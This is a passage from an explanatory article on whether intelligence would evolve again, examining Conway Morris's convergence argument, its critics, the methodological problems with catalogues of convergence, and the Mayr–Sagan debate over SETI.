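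Some early maze agents had many single-receptor eyes, much like the units of an insect's compound eye, but from about generation 15 many switched to fewer eyes with more receptors. These resembled the unusual eyes of the Strepsiptera, a small group of parasitic insects, rather than the usual insect eye. Tiwary and colleagues suggest that their model leaves out some of what makes ordinary compound eyes successful, such as the way nerve cells pool signals. *Paleoinspired Vision* (2024), which simulates the evolution of colour vision, describes its model as a way to test hypotheses rather than "a literal replay of evolutionary history", and that description also fits the maze model.

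### What the replays can say about intelligence

None of these experiments tests whether intelligence would evolve again, and their short timescales alone would make that difficult. At 25 years per human generation, 70,000 generations would take about 1.75 million years, less time than human brains have taken to enlarge. Bacteria in a flask also have no nervous system and few ecological niches to occupy.

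Lenski's twelve populations probably make evolution look more repeatable than it would be across whole histories of life, because they began as copies of one another and so had the same genes to modify. In an alternative history that diverged in the Cambrian, or before the first animals, selection would act on very different organisms. If convergence weakens as lineages grow apart, the strong parallels between the twelve populations are weak evidence of what would happen after half a billion years of separation.

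With only twelve populations, the experiment may also make outcomes look rarer than they are. Only one population evolved citrate use, yet many other bacterial species could already live on citrate. As the earlier calculation showed, an unlikely trait can become common if there are enough lineages. The citrate experiment therefore supports Gould's view of what happens within a lineage, but it doesn't show that life as a whole depends on similar luck.

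For the study of intelligence, the most useful lesson of the long-term *E. coli* experiment may be which kinds of traits are likely to be contingent. Blount, Borland and Lenski suggested in 2008 that history matters most for innovations that selection cannot easily build up gradually. Fitness on glucose rose in all twelve populations because each improvement was useful immediately. Citrate use needed earlier mutations that selection could not have favoured for the sake of citrate, since the cells could not yet use it. If every small increase in learning or memory helped the animal that had it, intelligence would be more like fitness on glucose, and many lineages might evolve towards it. If intelligence first needed several changes that spread for unrelated reasons, it would be more like citrate use. Experiments with bacteria cannot show which comparison is better, because that depends on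 how brains evolved.

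## Why did Conway Morris conclude that humanlike minds were bound to appear?

In his 2010 paper *Evolution*, Conway Morris accepted that luck had decided which of Lenski's populations evolved to use citrate. But many other microbes use it, and wild *E. coli* can gain the ability from plasmids, small loops of DNA that pass between bacteria. He therefore called the contingency "genuine, but of only parochial relevance". He reasons about minds in much the same way, arguing that accidents may decide which lineage reaches a good solution, but that some lineage will eventually reach it.

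Conway Morris made the full case in his 2003 book *Life's Solution: Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*. One chapter, *The non-prevalence of humanoids?*, has the same title as Simpson's 1964 paper, with a question mark added.

### The argument of *Life's Solution*

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Only a tiny fraction of imaginable organisms would work.
2. Natural selection keeps pushing lineages towards designs that do work, and can usually reach them by modifying parts that already exist.
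3. Separate lineages therefore evolve the same designs again and again.
4. The features that distinguish humans, such as large brains, toolmaking and culture, have also evolved repeatedly, at least in simple forms.
5. Sooner or later, some species will therefore combine these features and be much like us.

In *Inevitable Humans*, the philosopher Holmes Rolston (2005) quotes what Conway Morris calls his main theme, that "all the principal properties that characterize humans are convergent". Conway Morris adds that Earth should stay habitable for another billion years, which leaves plenty of time for humanlike minds to evolve.

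Conway Morris uses wheels as an example of a design that does not work in nature. Wheels move loads very efficiently, yet animals have legs, fins and wings instead. In a review of *Life's Solution*, the philosopher Michael Ruse repeats Conway Morris's explanation that wheels need flat, hard surfaces and much of the natural world is mud. In an interview for the series *Why Are We Here?*, Conway Morris said that the number of possible organisms far exceeds the number of particles in the visible universe, yet life on Earth has arrived at only a handful of solutions. This comparison does not show that the other possibilities would fail. The physicist Sean Carroll (2022), who interviewed him for the podcast *Mindscape*, points out that evolution will never produce more than a small fraction of possible genomes. Some good designs may be missing only because no lineage has come near them.

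Conway Morris argues that selection can reach complex designs, pointing out that many of their parts are older than the designs. Sponges have no nerves, but they have many of the proteins that other animals use to receive signals at the junctions between nerve cells. Acetylcholine, a chemical that carries such signals, also occurs in plants, and the growing tips of bamboo can contain 80 times the concentration found in a rat's brain. Bacteria separately evolved counterparts to the sodium channels that help nerves fire. Conway Morris infers that a nervous system was fairly likely to evolve.

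Rolston, by contrast, concludes that old parts make a new organ possible but not inevitable, and that nobody could have predicted most of their new uses. He also doubts that anything in the earliest microbes made it likely that one cell would absorb another and turn it into mitochondria, the structures that supply complex cells with energy. Conway Morris's 2010 paper suggests that mitochondria may have originated more than once and that heavy gene loss could have erased the evidence. That is possible, but current evidence favours a single origin. Conway Morris has a better case with chloroplasts, the structures that capture light in plants, because an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired a similar partner in a separate event.

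### From eyes to crows

Conway Morris's best-known example is the camera eye, in which a lens focuses light onto a retina. Humans and octopuses both have one, although their last common ancestor, a wormlike animal that lived more than 500 million years ago, had very simple eyes at most. He counts about seven independent origins, including one in a jellyfish. He predicts that intelligent aliens would have camera eyes, because compound eyes would have to be several metres across to serve a human's needs.

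In *Life's Solution: The Predictability of Evolution across the Galaxy*, one of his Gifford Lectures at Edinburgh, Conway Morris gave a chemical and a social example of convergence. Carbonic anhydrase, an enzyme that helps carbon dioxide react with water, has evolved at least five times, and he expects it wherever there is carbon-based life. Sperm whales and elephants have independently evolved similar societies.

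Conway Morris relies heavily on crows and primates in his argument about intelligence. According to the Faraday Institute's *Why do we do these crazy things*, a summary of one of his talks, both groups independently evolved mental tools including imagination and the ability to anticipate events. He also cites the separate evolution of large brains in Old World and New World monkeys. *A Convergence of Minds*, a study of how his thought developed, quotes his conclusion that big brains were inevitable once primates existed. In *Life's Solution* he wrote that if humans had not walked out of Africa, similar creatures would probably have come out of South America carrying tools. The monkeys are weaker evidence than the crows, because both groups of monkeys inherited a primate brain and primate hands.

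Some of his parallels are looser still. He compares human farming with that of leafcutter ants, which grow fungus on pieces of leaf. Rolston replies that the ants' behaviour is genetically fixed, whereas people teach each generation how to choose seeds and plough the ground.

Even if every component of a human mind has evolved repeatedly, a single species will not necessarily evolve them all. Suppose a humanlike mind requires five features, and each occurs independently in one lineage in a hundred. All five would then occur together in only one lineage in ten billion. The odds are much better if some features make others more likely to evolve, as would happen if nimble hands made a larger brain more useful. Conway Morris provides some evidence of this with his idea of "mammal-ness", a group of traits, including parental care, social living and speech-like calls, that has also appeared in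 birds. To support his conclusion, he needs more evidence that the important features tend to evolve together.

Critics also question whether there was a niche for an intelligent species to fill. Ruse cites Lewontin's argument that organisms partly create their own niches, so we cannot assume that a niche for consciousness existed before any conscious animal did. The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne notes on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, that no snake has evolved to eat grass in 125 million years, although grass is plentiful. Conway Morris told Carroll that "the organism makes a niche". If so, the fact that humans have a niche today is poor evidence that it existed before we did.

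### How much like us?

The dispute arises partly because, as Foote suggested, the two sides are discussing different kinds of outcome. In 1998 Conway Morris accepted that whales might not evolve again, but he thought large, fast animals that filter food from the sea were more or less inevitable. Foote asked why, in that case, whale-like creatures took so long to appear. He suggested that mammals had an unusual advantage. Adaptations for suckling let them close off the mouth from the lungs, so a whale can feed at speed with its mouth open, whereas a reptile would drown. If he is right, even a very general way of life can depend on the peculiarities of one lineage.

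Gould and Conway Morris disagreed partly because one was discussing details and the other generalities, but their views also conflicted directly. In 2003 Conway Morris expected any suitable planet to have animals very much like mammals, and some of those to be very much like apes. This is far more specific than predicting that intelligence will evolve, and Gould's thesis plainly contradicts it. By 2022 Conway Morris's prediction was less specific. He told Carroll that he did not mind which lineage became intelligent, as long as it was warm-blooded, had a large brain, could handle objects and used tools to make other tools.

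He also rejects Gould's claim that mammals needed an asteroid to displace the dinosaurs. In *The Paradoxes of Evolutionary Convergence* (2022), he argues that mass extinctions mostly speed up changes that are already under way. Mammals were diversifying long before the impact. Without it, he thinks, they would have taken over the cooler regions when the climate cooled some 30 million years later, and toolmaking primates or their equivalents would eventually have displaced the dinosaurs. By his estimate, the impact brought this forward by about 50 million years. This alternative history is hard to test, and it assumes that cold would have favoured mammals over dinosaurs, even though birds, which are dinosaurs, are also warm-blooded.

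### Inevitable humans in a lonely universe

The subtitle of *Life's Solution*, "Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe", is not contradictory, because humanlike minds are held to be inevitable only once life has begun. Suitable planets may be very rare, as the book's jacket emphasises, and life may seldom begin even on those.

The chance that a planet produces humanlike minds is the chance that the planet is suitable, times the chance that life begins on a suitable planet, times the chance that life leads to such minds. Conway Morris puts the last chance close to one. If the first two multiply to one in 10^24, a universe with 10^22 planets would still probably contain no one else like us.

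Conway Morris's evidence that life seldom begins is weaker than his evidence for convergence. A review on Freethought Blogs (2007) points out that he relies on how intricate life's molecules are and how little we know about their origin. Neither establishes how probable that origin was. The biochemist Christian de Duve, whom Rolston quotes, agreed that evolution was bound to produce minds but thought that life was also bound to begin under the right conditions.

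By 2022 Conway Morris had a different reason for thinking we are alone. He now accepts that the Milky Way has an enormous number of Earth-like planets and many solar systems billions of years older than ours. He estimates that a civilization could spread across the galaxy in about 100 million years. If humanlike species were common, some should have reached Earth long ago, perhaps before our ancestors had evolved very far. Since nobody has found any trace of them, he concludes that they do not exist.

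This makes it harder to defend the claim that minds are inevitable. If suitable planets are common, the absence of visitors could mean that life rarely begins, that it rarely produces humanlike minds, or that such minds are common but travel between stars is too difficult, a possibility he raised with Carroll. He also allowed that the older planets might have no life, which would preserve his original position. In the 2022 paper, however, he suggests a more radical answer, that the universe may be more than matter, and mentions navy pilots' reports of unidentified objects as a possible hint. Those reports do not help explain why only one planet would produce humanlike minds.

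### The gap between animals and people

In 2003, evidence from other animals made Conway Morris confident that minds like ours would evolve. He described dolphins and bonobos as "poised on the threshold of articulation" and said that the evolution of language was inevitable. In *Eyes to See, Brains to Think*, another of his Gifford Lectures from 2006–07, he argued that play, song and toolmaking in crows pointed to sentience being inevitable. He also suggested that there might be only one kind of mind that could evolve.

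Since then he has put more emphasis on what animals cannot do. In the abstract of a talk he gave in Tokyo in 2016, he argued that animals will never match human abstraction or understand jokes, irony or complex numbers. The writer of Smithsonian magazine's *Are Humans Freaks of Nature?*, which reports on the abstract, noticed that this seemed to conflict with the 2003 book. In *From Extraterrestrials to Animal Minds* (2022), Conway Morris treats the idea that animal minds are simpler versions of ours as one of six "myths" about evolution.

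One of his examples is an experiment in which crows learn to drop stones into a tube of water to bring floating food within reach. In a harder version, some tubes are connected out of sight beneath the floor. Conway Morris reports that children quickly work out which tubes to use, whereas crows can learn only by trial and error. He concludes that crows do not understand cause and effect.

He also argues that animals other than ants do not really teach. Adult meerkats respond to their pups' calls by bringing them dead scorpions first, then live ones without stings, and finally intact ones. This can look like training, but when experimenters change the calls, the adults bring the wrong kind of scorpion. He adds that wild animals never use one tool to make another. He acknowledges that many researchers would disagree about animal minds.

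Conway Morris's later work shifts his emphasis more than it reverses his position. Rolston found both views in *Life's Solution*, where Conway Morris wrote that cultural abilities form a continuum but also that humans are now "utterly different". In 2022 he still accepted that humans evolved from other primates, and told Carroll that something like a human was "pretty likely" to evolve on most planets.

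Even so, the new emphasis weakens the earlier argument. If crows reason as humans do, but more simply, evolution has gone part of the way to a human mind at least twice. If they do not reason at all, they show only that clever problem solving can evolve repeatedly, and humanlike thought would then have evolved in only one surviving lineage. Conway Morris could reply that one lineage is enough, and that many clever species provide many opportunities. But we do not know how likely each of them is to evolve humanlike thought.

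Conway Morris also dismisses as circular the usual explanations for the step, such as larger brains, chance mutations and larger populations. Jonathan Clarke (2022), who reviewed the book for a journal of science and Christianity, asks how human minds arose from those of earlier primates, if they did. Without an answer, it is difficult to see why humanlike minds should arise in other histories of life.

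Conway Morris has suggested that the brain may work like an antenna, giving access to a mind that it does not produce. Different species with complex enough brains might then discover the same music, mathematics and language. As evidence that the brain does not produce the mind, he told Carroll about people who function with very little brain tissue, and about patients with Alzheimer's disease who briefly recover their memories shortly before death. Such cases are rare and hard to interpret, and may show only how well a damaged brain can adapt. The theory also does not explain why crows and dolphins, which have complex brains, have on his account discovered very little.

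### Did human intelligence evolve only once?

Coyne's main objection is that human intelligence is not an example of convergence. In *Simon Conway Morris becomes a creationist* (2009), a post on Why Evolution Is True, he points out that convergence requires at least two species, whereas the rational human mind evolved only once. He has compared it to the elephant's trunk, which also evolved only once and which nobody calls inevitable. In *Paleobiologist Simon Conway Morris gives evidence for God from evolution* (2012), he accepts that dolphins and crows solve problems and communicate in fairly complex ways, but thinks these abilities fall well short of human intelligence.

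Coyne is right that a list of other convergences does not show that humanlike minds were inevitable. But Conway Morris's argument concerns the components of a human mind, and Coyne's concession about dolphins and crows supports that argument for some of them. The fact that humanlike minds evolved only once is also weak evidence against Conway Morris, because they appeared so recently that other lineages have had little time to follow. His later work, however, strengthens Coyne's objection by describing a wide gap between humans and other animals. The wider that gap is, the less we can learn from other animals about how often evolution would produce a humanlike mind.

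The biologist Richard Dawkins took a position between the two in a comment on Coyne's blog. He counted several dozen origins of eyes, about a dozen of stings, and four each of flight and echolocation. Language with phrases nested inside other phrases has evolved only once, as far as anyone knows. Dawkins concluded that it was not inevitable on Earth but not very unlikely either.

### The theological dispute

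Conway Morris is a Christian, and the final chapter of *Life's Solution* considers a possible theology of evolution. *A Convergence of Minds*, which compares him with the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, finds little theology in his 1998 book and much more from 2003 on. The Templeton Foundation, which funds work on science and religion, later offered $5 million for research on convergence, and Templeton Press published his books of 2015 and 2022.

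Coyne regards this work as natural theology, the attempt to support belief in God with evidence from nature. Conway Morris describes his aim as "congruence", or consistency between the history of life and Christian tradition. He rejects intelligent design and agrees with Dawkins that natural selection is blind. He told Carroll that he does not look for God's handprint in evolution, and that his faith rests partly on other grounds, including the historical evidence for the New Testament.

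His motive does not affect whether the biological evidence is good. Coyne himself, in *Simon Conway Morris's new book on evolutionary convergence* (2015), praised much of *Life's Solution* as the first concerted attempt to document convergence. Dawkins, an atheist, also emphasises convergence but thinks even an inevitable human mind would have no theological significance. Ruse points out that Gould also had a wider outlook, as an agnostic who thought nature could not reveal any ultimate meaning.

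Conway Morris's religious interests matter more where biological evidence is lacking, as with the idea of the brain as an antenna. Without that idea, his argument that complex cognition would evolve again is still reasonable, but it is much less convincing for the abilities that he himself believes only humans have.

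## How much can a list of convergences prove?

Conway Morris's argument for humanlike minds depends on a long list of convergences. Few biologists doubt that most cases on such lists are genuine. But biologists disagree about what the lists show, because they have no agreed way to decide which cases belong on them or how much each should count.

### How the catalogues are made

The two well-known catalogues of convergence are Conway Morris's *Life's Solution* and the palaeontologist George McGhee's *Convergent Evolution: Limited Forms Most Beautiful* (2011). McGhee covers animals, plants, ecosystems, molecules and minds. For each trait, he gives a table of the lineages that have converged on it (Klimentidis 2012, *On the Limits of Diversity*). Conway Morris arranges his examples by theme, under headings such as "Hearing convergence", "Thinking convergence?" and "Honorary mammals". With funding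 from the Templeton Foundation, he and two colleagues later spent several years assembling hundreds of examples for a website, the Map of Life. The University of Cambridge announced the site with the example of two desert lizards, one Australian and one North American, which both collect drinking water through their skin even though their lineages have been separate for 150 million years.

Powell and Mariscal argue that a list like this counts against Gould only if it supports three further claims: that the same design problems come up throughout the history of life, that only a few solutions work, and that selection can reach those solutions whatever body a lineage has inherited. Conway Morris moves quickly from the list to the conclusion. In the University of Cambridge's *Map of life predicts ET so where is he*, he says that convergence is everywhere, and that if evolution is broadly predictable,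 "what applies on Earth will apply across the Milky Way".

His definition makes this step look easier than it is. The Great Story, a website that collects examples of convergence, quotes him as defining it as a recurrent tendency to arrive at "the same solution to a particular need". That definition assumes that every similarity is a solution and that a need produced it. *What does convergent evolution mean?* (2015) recommends defining convergence purely as a pattern and investigating the cause separately, because random change can produce considerable similarity. Losos (2011), in *Convergence, Adaptation, and Constraint*, cites simulations in which lineages changed only by genetic drift and still converged quite often. DNA has only four letters, so distant relatives will sometimes acquire the same substitution by chance. Chance is not a serious explanation for a camera eye, but for simple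 traits we need to know how many matches it would have produced on its own.

Even when selection did cause the similarities, a catalogue can mislead in at least four ways.

### Lineages that never converged

McGhee's tables list the lineages that evolved a trait, but not those that faced the same problem and never evolved it. The biologist Jonathan Losos told the writer Tam Hunt in 2018 that one could also compile long lists of non-convergence, but that "we don't know the denominator". An article in Nautilus gives some possible examples of non-convergence, including the platypus, the kangaroo and the koala.

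Losos credits the point about the denominator to Lenski. *Convergence and Divergence in a Long-Term Experiment with Bacteria* (2017) notes that a well-designed experiment can measure convergence because researchers know how many populations could have converged. In Lenski's long-term evolution experiment, all twelve populations evolved larger cells, eight acquired mutations in a regulatory gene called *spoT*, and one evolved the ability to use citrate, according to the experiment's page *Repeatability of Evolution*. A catalogue like McGhee's would include the larger cells and the *spoT* mutations as convergences, but not the use of citrate.

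An invented example shows how much the denominator matters. Suppose a catalogue lists 20 independent origins of a certain digging claw. If only 25 lineages ever took up burrowing, 80 per cent of them evolved the claw. If 2,000 did, only 1 per cent evolved it. The catalogue entry would be the same in both cases. The table applies these two rates to other histories of life, assuming that every burrowing lineage has the same chance of evolving the claw, independently of the others.

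| Burrowing lineages in another history | Chance of at least one claw if 20 of 25 evolved it here | Chance if 20 of 2,000 evolved it here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1% |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 5% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 39% |
| 2,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

At the higher rate, the claw evolves in almost any history with a few burrowers. At the lower rate, it is still nearly certain to evolve in a history with as many burrowers as ours, but it often won't in histories with fewer. Twenty convergences might therefore mean that burrowing almost inevitably leads to the claw, or just that Earth has had many burrowers.

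Real opportunities for convergence are hard to count. Thirty related species of burrowing mouse might be thirty opportunities or one. A lineage whose feet did not change might have lived in softer soil, so it may not have had the same opportunity.

### Descriptions loose enough to match

In *Convergence, contingency & morphospace*, a review of McGhee's book, the philosopher Adrian Currie (2012) uses vultures to show that whether two groups match depends on how they are described. The vultures of Europe, Asia and Africa are related to hawks and eagles, while American vultures are more closely related to storks. Both groups have bare heads, hooked beaks and very acidic stomachs, and both soar in search of carcasses. But American vultures find food by smell, the others rely on eyesight, and one African species is a vegetarian.

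Vultures still have a good deal in common, but Currie is more troubled by McGhee's treating hyenas and carrion beetles as ecological equivalents because both eat dead animals. Something will probably evolve to eat corpses, but we can infer almost nothing from this about what the animal will be like. McGhee similarly groups sea scorpions, sea turtles and penguins as swimmers with paddles. Currie objects that with categories this broad, convergence is bound to turn up everywhere.

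Broad descriptions can make even unique traits count as convergent. Conway Morris told the student magazine BlueSci (2011) that if he were given anything that had evolved only once, he would say it was convergent. Even where the evidence suggested that a trait was unique, he said, he could point to parallels in other systems, which ought at least to keep people's minds open. Keeping an open mind is reasonable, but if he can answer every unique trait this way, no trait could count as evidence against his view.

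The definition of intelligence is especially easy to stretch. Turner and Margenot review *The Deep Structure of Biology*, a collection of essays edited by Conway Morris. In one essay, a plant biologist defines intelligence as "adaptively variable behavior" and attributes it to plants. Turner and Margenot ask whether any living thing would fail to qualify. They cite the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who pointed out in a review of *Life's Solution* that whether a trait has evolved twice depends on how broadly one defines it. Conversely, a critic can rule out any convergence by defining the trait narrowly enough, since even crows and chimpanzees don't solve problems in exactly the same way.

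### Repeats within one body plan

The skull of the thylacine, or Tasmanian wolf, looks remarkably like a grey wolf's, though the thylacine was a marsupial and Hunt puts the split between their lineages at about 180 million years ago. This is a striking convergence, but both animals inherited a mammal's skull, jaws and teeth. The resemblance is therefore much stronger evidence of what a mammal tends to become when it hunts large prey than of what would evolve without mammals.

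Salamanders are a clearer case. Many species have gone from five toes to four. Losos explains that the number of toes depends partly on the number of cells in the embryonic limb bud, so a salamander that evolves a smaller body or larger cells is liable to lose a toe. A simple count would include each species as an independent origin of the four-toed foot, although many of these cases result from one inherited rule of development. Selection may not have favoured the loss of a toe itself.

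### Lists that begin with people

The University of Cambridge, reporting on one of Conway Morris's later books, says he considers certain things inevitable once life has begun, including proteins, eyes, limbs, intelligence, toolmaking and the capacity for orgasm, all of which humans have.

Starting from human traits is reasonable if the question is whether humans would evolve again, but it is a mistake to treat the matches as evidence that evolution was heading towards us. Explaining events by the goal they lead to is called *teleology*, and a one-sided choice of examples can create the impression of a goal where there was none. We could make a similar list for the platypus, since ducks have bills, snakes have venom and some fish can sense electric fields, but nobody concludes that evolution was heading towards the platypus. Turner and Margenot report a related warning from Michael Ruse,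 that an organ can have a purpose for an animal even if evolutionary history has none.

Many of the convergences Conway Morris has collected have nothing to do with people, such as the lizards that drink through their skin. The list becomes biased when someone selects only the convergences on humanlike traits and leaves out the human traits that have no match in other lineages.

### Sorting the list

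Powell and Mariscal propose a way to repair the argument from convergence. They argue that its supporters have treated repeated outcomes with very different causes as equally good evidence, which they call the *lumping problem*. It arises partly because the usual broad definition of convergence includes traits built with machinery inherited from a common ancestor. McGhee's tables contain much of the information about ancestry needed to identify these cases, but Powell and Mariscal complain that he doesn't use it to do so. Lumping also weakens McGhee's own position, because it makes the best evidence against Gould hard to distinguish from weak examples.

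They first separate Gouldian repetition from all other repeated outcomes, which they call *true convergence*. Gouldian repetition comes from inherited machinery that could easily have been different, so it supports none of the three claims that the case against Gould needs. The inherited body may have created the problem that the repeated trait solves, narrowed the range of solutions and made one of them attainable.

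But some developmental and molecular biases extend beyond a single lineage. The hammerhead ribozyme, a piece of RNA that cuts itself, has evolved many times, quite possibly because of how RNA sequences fold into shapes. That bias would presumably operate wherever there is RNA. Repeated evolution can therefore be robust even when selection is not the main reason for it.

Powell and Mariscal then assess each convergence by its specificity, independence and scope.

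*Specificity* is the number of features that the separate cases share at a given level, such as proteins or anatomy. Blubber is more specific than insulation. The antifreeze protein AFP type II has evolved a handful of times, whereas animals, plants, fungi and microbes have evolved many different ice-binding proteins. Less specific traits are more likely to recur in other histories, but Gould could accept that they would recur without giving up anything important. Engineers who copy natural designs face a similar difficulty. According to *Convergence and Reducibility as Transferability Filters in Biomimetic Design*, finding that many lineages perform the same function shows that the problem is real, but not that any one solution is worth copying.

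*Independence* is the degree to which the separate cases arose without shared developmental machinery. The best way to measure it is to find out what the shared genes do, for example by disabling them. Where nobody has done this, Powell and Mariscal use how distantly the lineages are related as a rough guide. Red, trumpet-shaped flowers that attract hummingbirds have evolved nearly 20 times, but only among closely related groups of plants. Live birth has evolved more than twice as often, in much more distantly related lineages and through very different machinery. Stinging hairs have evolved in both plants and animals.

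Deep homology can make kinship misleading, and genetic evidence can also be hard to interpret. Scossa and colleagues point out that biologists have not settled what counts as the same mechanism, including whether two different mutations in one gene do. Losos adds that repeated changes in a single gene do not prove that lineages had no other option, because several routes may have been available and selection may have favoured the same one each time.

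*Scope* is how common the conditions a trait needs are. A trait that needs five common conditions and one rare one has narrow scope, because it can evolve only where the rare condition is met. Vessels for carrying water have evolved far fewer times than flowers adapted to beetles, but Powell and Mariscal expect the vessels to be much more widespread on other planets, since the physics of moving water is the same everywhere.

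Currie criticizes McGhee partly for treating the limits on what works as if they came from physics and would therefore hold on any planet like Earth. This is partly true of wings, but other traits depend on other organisms. A cheetah's sprint is useful only if there is fast prey to chase, and camouflage is useful only if something is looking. Physical law also leaves a lot of room for variety, even among wings.

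### Flowers, lizards, swimmers and eyes

More than 20 groups of plants have evolved flowers specialised for pollination by beetles. The number is impressive and the flowers are fairly specific. But they all evolved from other flowers, and their scope is very narrow because they need beetles. If beetles are radically contingent, so are the flowers that depend on them. The same goes for ant mimicry in insects and spiders, which Conway Morris discusses. It has evolved more than 70 times, but we can infer little from that about a history without ants.

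Losos studies *Anolis* lizards, which have repeatedly evolved the same set of body types on different Caribbean islands, such as long-legged runners in open places and short-legged climbers on narrow branches. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* lists them among the spectacular cases that seem to refute Gould, and Losos and Beatty have both interpreted them that way. Powell and Mariscal disagree. They argue that although the sea kept the islands apart, the lizards that arrived had almost the same bodies and developed in the same way, so their later evolution is not a sound test of Gould's thesis.

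When Powell and Mariscal wrote in 2015, researchers had not yet identified most of the genes responsible, so the claim that the lizards share machinery was a reasonable inference based largely on how closely they are related. The anoles are still excellent evidence that selection can repeat itself in detail when it starts with similar animals. Losos is entitled to conclude that evolution is often predictable on that scale, but the anoles cannot show that lizards would evolve in the first place.

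*Streamlined swimmers.* McGhee predicts that any large, fast swimmer in the ocean of Europa, one of Jupiter's moons, would look "very similar to" a porpoise, an ichthyosaur, a swordfish or a shark. The prediction is probably right if it means only that the animal would taper at both ends, since squid have evolved a similar outline with a very different body. The shape has high independence and broad scope, but it is the kind of general feature Gould would probably have accepted.

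If McGhee means that the animal would also resemble a porpoise in other ways, such as its fins and tail, there is much less evidence. Only vertebrates have evolved this more detailed dolphin-like body, so their shared skeleton may explain why it evolved repeatedly. The evidence for the tapered outline does not support the prediction about fins and tail.

Powell and Mariscal consider image-forming eyes among the strongest cases against Gould. Camera eyes are specific, with a particular arrangement of lens and retina, and they have evolved in vertebrates, molluscs, arthropods, jellyfish and their relatives, and even some single-celled organisms. Their scope is broad because light is common and the laws of optics are universal. Suitable materials also seem easy to find, since different lineages have made transparent lenses from various proteins they already had.

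The main objection is that the examples may not be independent. Flies and vertebrates share the eye-development gene *Pax-6*, and Gould regarded such shared genes as evidence that their eyes were not truly independent and might have developed from the same inherited basis. The common ancestor of nearly all animals with left and right sides also seems to have had both main types of light-sensitive cell.

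Powell and Mariscal reply that the ancestor probably had no complex eye, although it had the gene and the cells. More importantly, *Pax-6* triggers eye development but does not determine the features that make two eyes alike, which is why the mouse gene produced a fly's facets in a fly. To show that eyes are a Gouldian repetition, a critic would have to show that inherited machinery shaped the lens and retina and that this machinery could easily have been different.

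This is a good answer about the form of eyes but a less complete one about how often they evolve, because a ready-made switch and a supply of light-sensitive cells might have made each new eye easier to build without affecting its design. The single-celled organisms have no embryo or tissues, so the developmental machinery of animals cannot explain their lenses. But they may have inherited the ability to detect light from the same source as animals. The case for eyes therefore assumes that light-sensitive cells already exist, but it still challenges Gould's claims about replaying the history of animals.

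### Are a few deep convergences enough?

Sorting the cases this way makes the list much shorter. A defender of convergence can reply that a short list is enough. Gould's thesis is about whether important outcomes would appear at all in other histories, so a few convergences that pass all three tests are strong evidence against it, even if thousands of other lineages never converged.

About 70 lineages, for example, have eyespots, simple patches that detect light, and the vast majority have never evolved a distinct lens. By that count, lineages usually fail to converge. Powell and Mariscal answer that the ratio doesn't matter, because a low chance in each lineage can still make the outcome likely somewhere in the history of life.

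They are right about histories that offer as many opportunities as ours. But at the lower rate in the invented example, a history with only 50 burrowers would probably have no claw. The ratio therefore matters whenever another history might offer fewer opportunities, which is a real possibility for minds. Simple light-sensitive patches are common and need few resources to build, but far fewer lineages have large bodies, complex nervous systems and lives in which learning is useful.

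There is also no agreed way to identify a failure to converge. If a lineage with an eyespot never evolved a lens, a defender of convergence can say that it had no use for one, perhaps because it lived in murky water or hardly moved. This may well be true, but if some difference in conditions can explain every failure, nothing will count as a failure. Powell and Mariscal raise this problem without solving it. The obvious remedy is to decide which conditions matter before finding out which lineages converged.

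### What a fair catalogue of minds would record

Speed and Arbuckle (2016), in *Quantification provides a conceptual basis for convergent evolution*, propose measuring how often convergence happens and how strong it is. However, Grossnickle, Brightly and colleagues, in *Challenges and advances in measuring phenotypic convergence*, tested some widely used measures and found that they often classified diverging lineages as convergent. A catalogue of cognitive convergence would need even more care, because minds are harder to measure than bones.

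A useful list of convergences would have to begin with a narrow description of each ability, written before anyone looked for matches. "Intelligence" is too broad, and so is "tool use". Crows that drop stones into water to raise floating food could have one entry for learning to do this, with the number of trials they needed, and another for understanding why it works, which they may not do. Similar behaviour can come from quite different mental processes. Losos describes an equivalent problem with plants. Several lineages evolved tall trunks with branches at the top, but some extinct ones lacked the tissues needed to stand for long and probably grew tall only to reproduce.

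Each entry would also list the animals that researchers tested without success, and the lineages that seem to have faced the same problem but never evolved the ability. Untested species would need a separate category. Otherwise the catalogue would mostly reflect which animals scientists like to study, and they have given far more puzzles to crows and apes than to most other animals.

Researchers have reported complex cognition in birds, mammals and cephalopods. For each pair of these groups, the catalogue would have to record what both inherited from their common ancestor. A crow and a chimpanzee both have a vertebrate brain, whereas an octopus is much more distantly related to either. Shared nerve cells or genes would not by themselves rule out that an ability evolved independently. As with *Pax-6*, the question would be whether they shaped the ability or only made a nervous system possible.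 The catalogue would also have to record the conditions that the ability depends on, such as hands, long childhoods or life in groups, and how common each one is.

Finally, the catalogue would include abilities that matter to other animals but that people lack or have only weakly, such as navigating by echoes. It would also include human abilities with no known match. Language with phrases nested inside other phrases would be listed with only one lineage, and birdsong would be listed separately.

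## What did Mayr and Sagan disagree about?

Mayr and Sagan disagreed about whether the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), which has mostly meant listening for radio signals from other stars, was likely to succeed. Mayr thought it was hopeless because only one of Earth's many species has ever built a radio telescope. Sagan thought the prospects were much better because there are so many planets. They argued the matter in 1995 in *The Bioastronomy News*, a newsletter of the Planetary Society, which Sagan had helped to found. The society's magazine, *The Planetary Report*, reprinted the debate in a 1996 issue titled *SETI*, with the subtitle "Scientific Quest or Hopeful Folly?"

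### Simpson and the humanoids

Biologists had been making arguments like Mayr's for 30 years. In his 1964 paper, "The Non-prevalence of Humanoids", Simpson multiplied four probabilities. He thought there was a fair chance that suitable planets exist, a much lower but still appreciable chance that life had begun on them, an exceedingly small chance that this life had evolved in a predictable way, and an almost negligible chance that it had led to humanoids. He wrote that the product was probably not significantly greater than zero. In a passage that daviddarling.info quotes, he called the search "a gamble at the most adverse odds with history".

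Mayr based his low ratings on the history of life. *Life Beyond Earth and the Evolutionary Synthesis* (Vakoch, 2013) quotes Simpson's view that the fossil record has "no central line" leading from single-celled organisms to humans. Each species, including humans, results from a long series of mutations, reshufflings of genes and environmental changes, and a different series would have produced different species.

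Sagan objected that this rules out copies of us but not other intelligent beings. Simpson had considered that possibility. He defined a humanoid as any natural organism with intelligence comparable to ours, whatever its anatomy. In Counterbalance's *Could E.T. Call Home?*, the anthropologist Irven DeVore quotes Simpson asking whether "humanoids in a broader sense" might have evolved through quite different histories. Simpson thought it extremely unlikely that anything within reach was enough like us "for real communication of thought".

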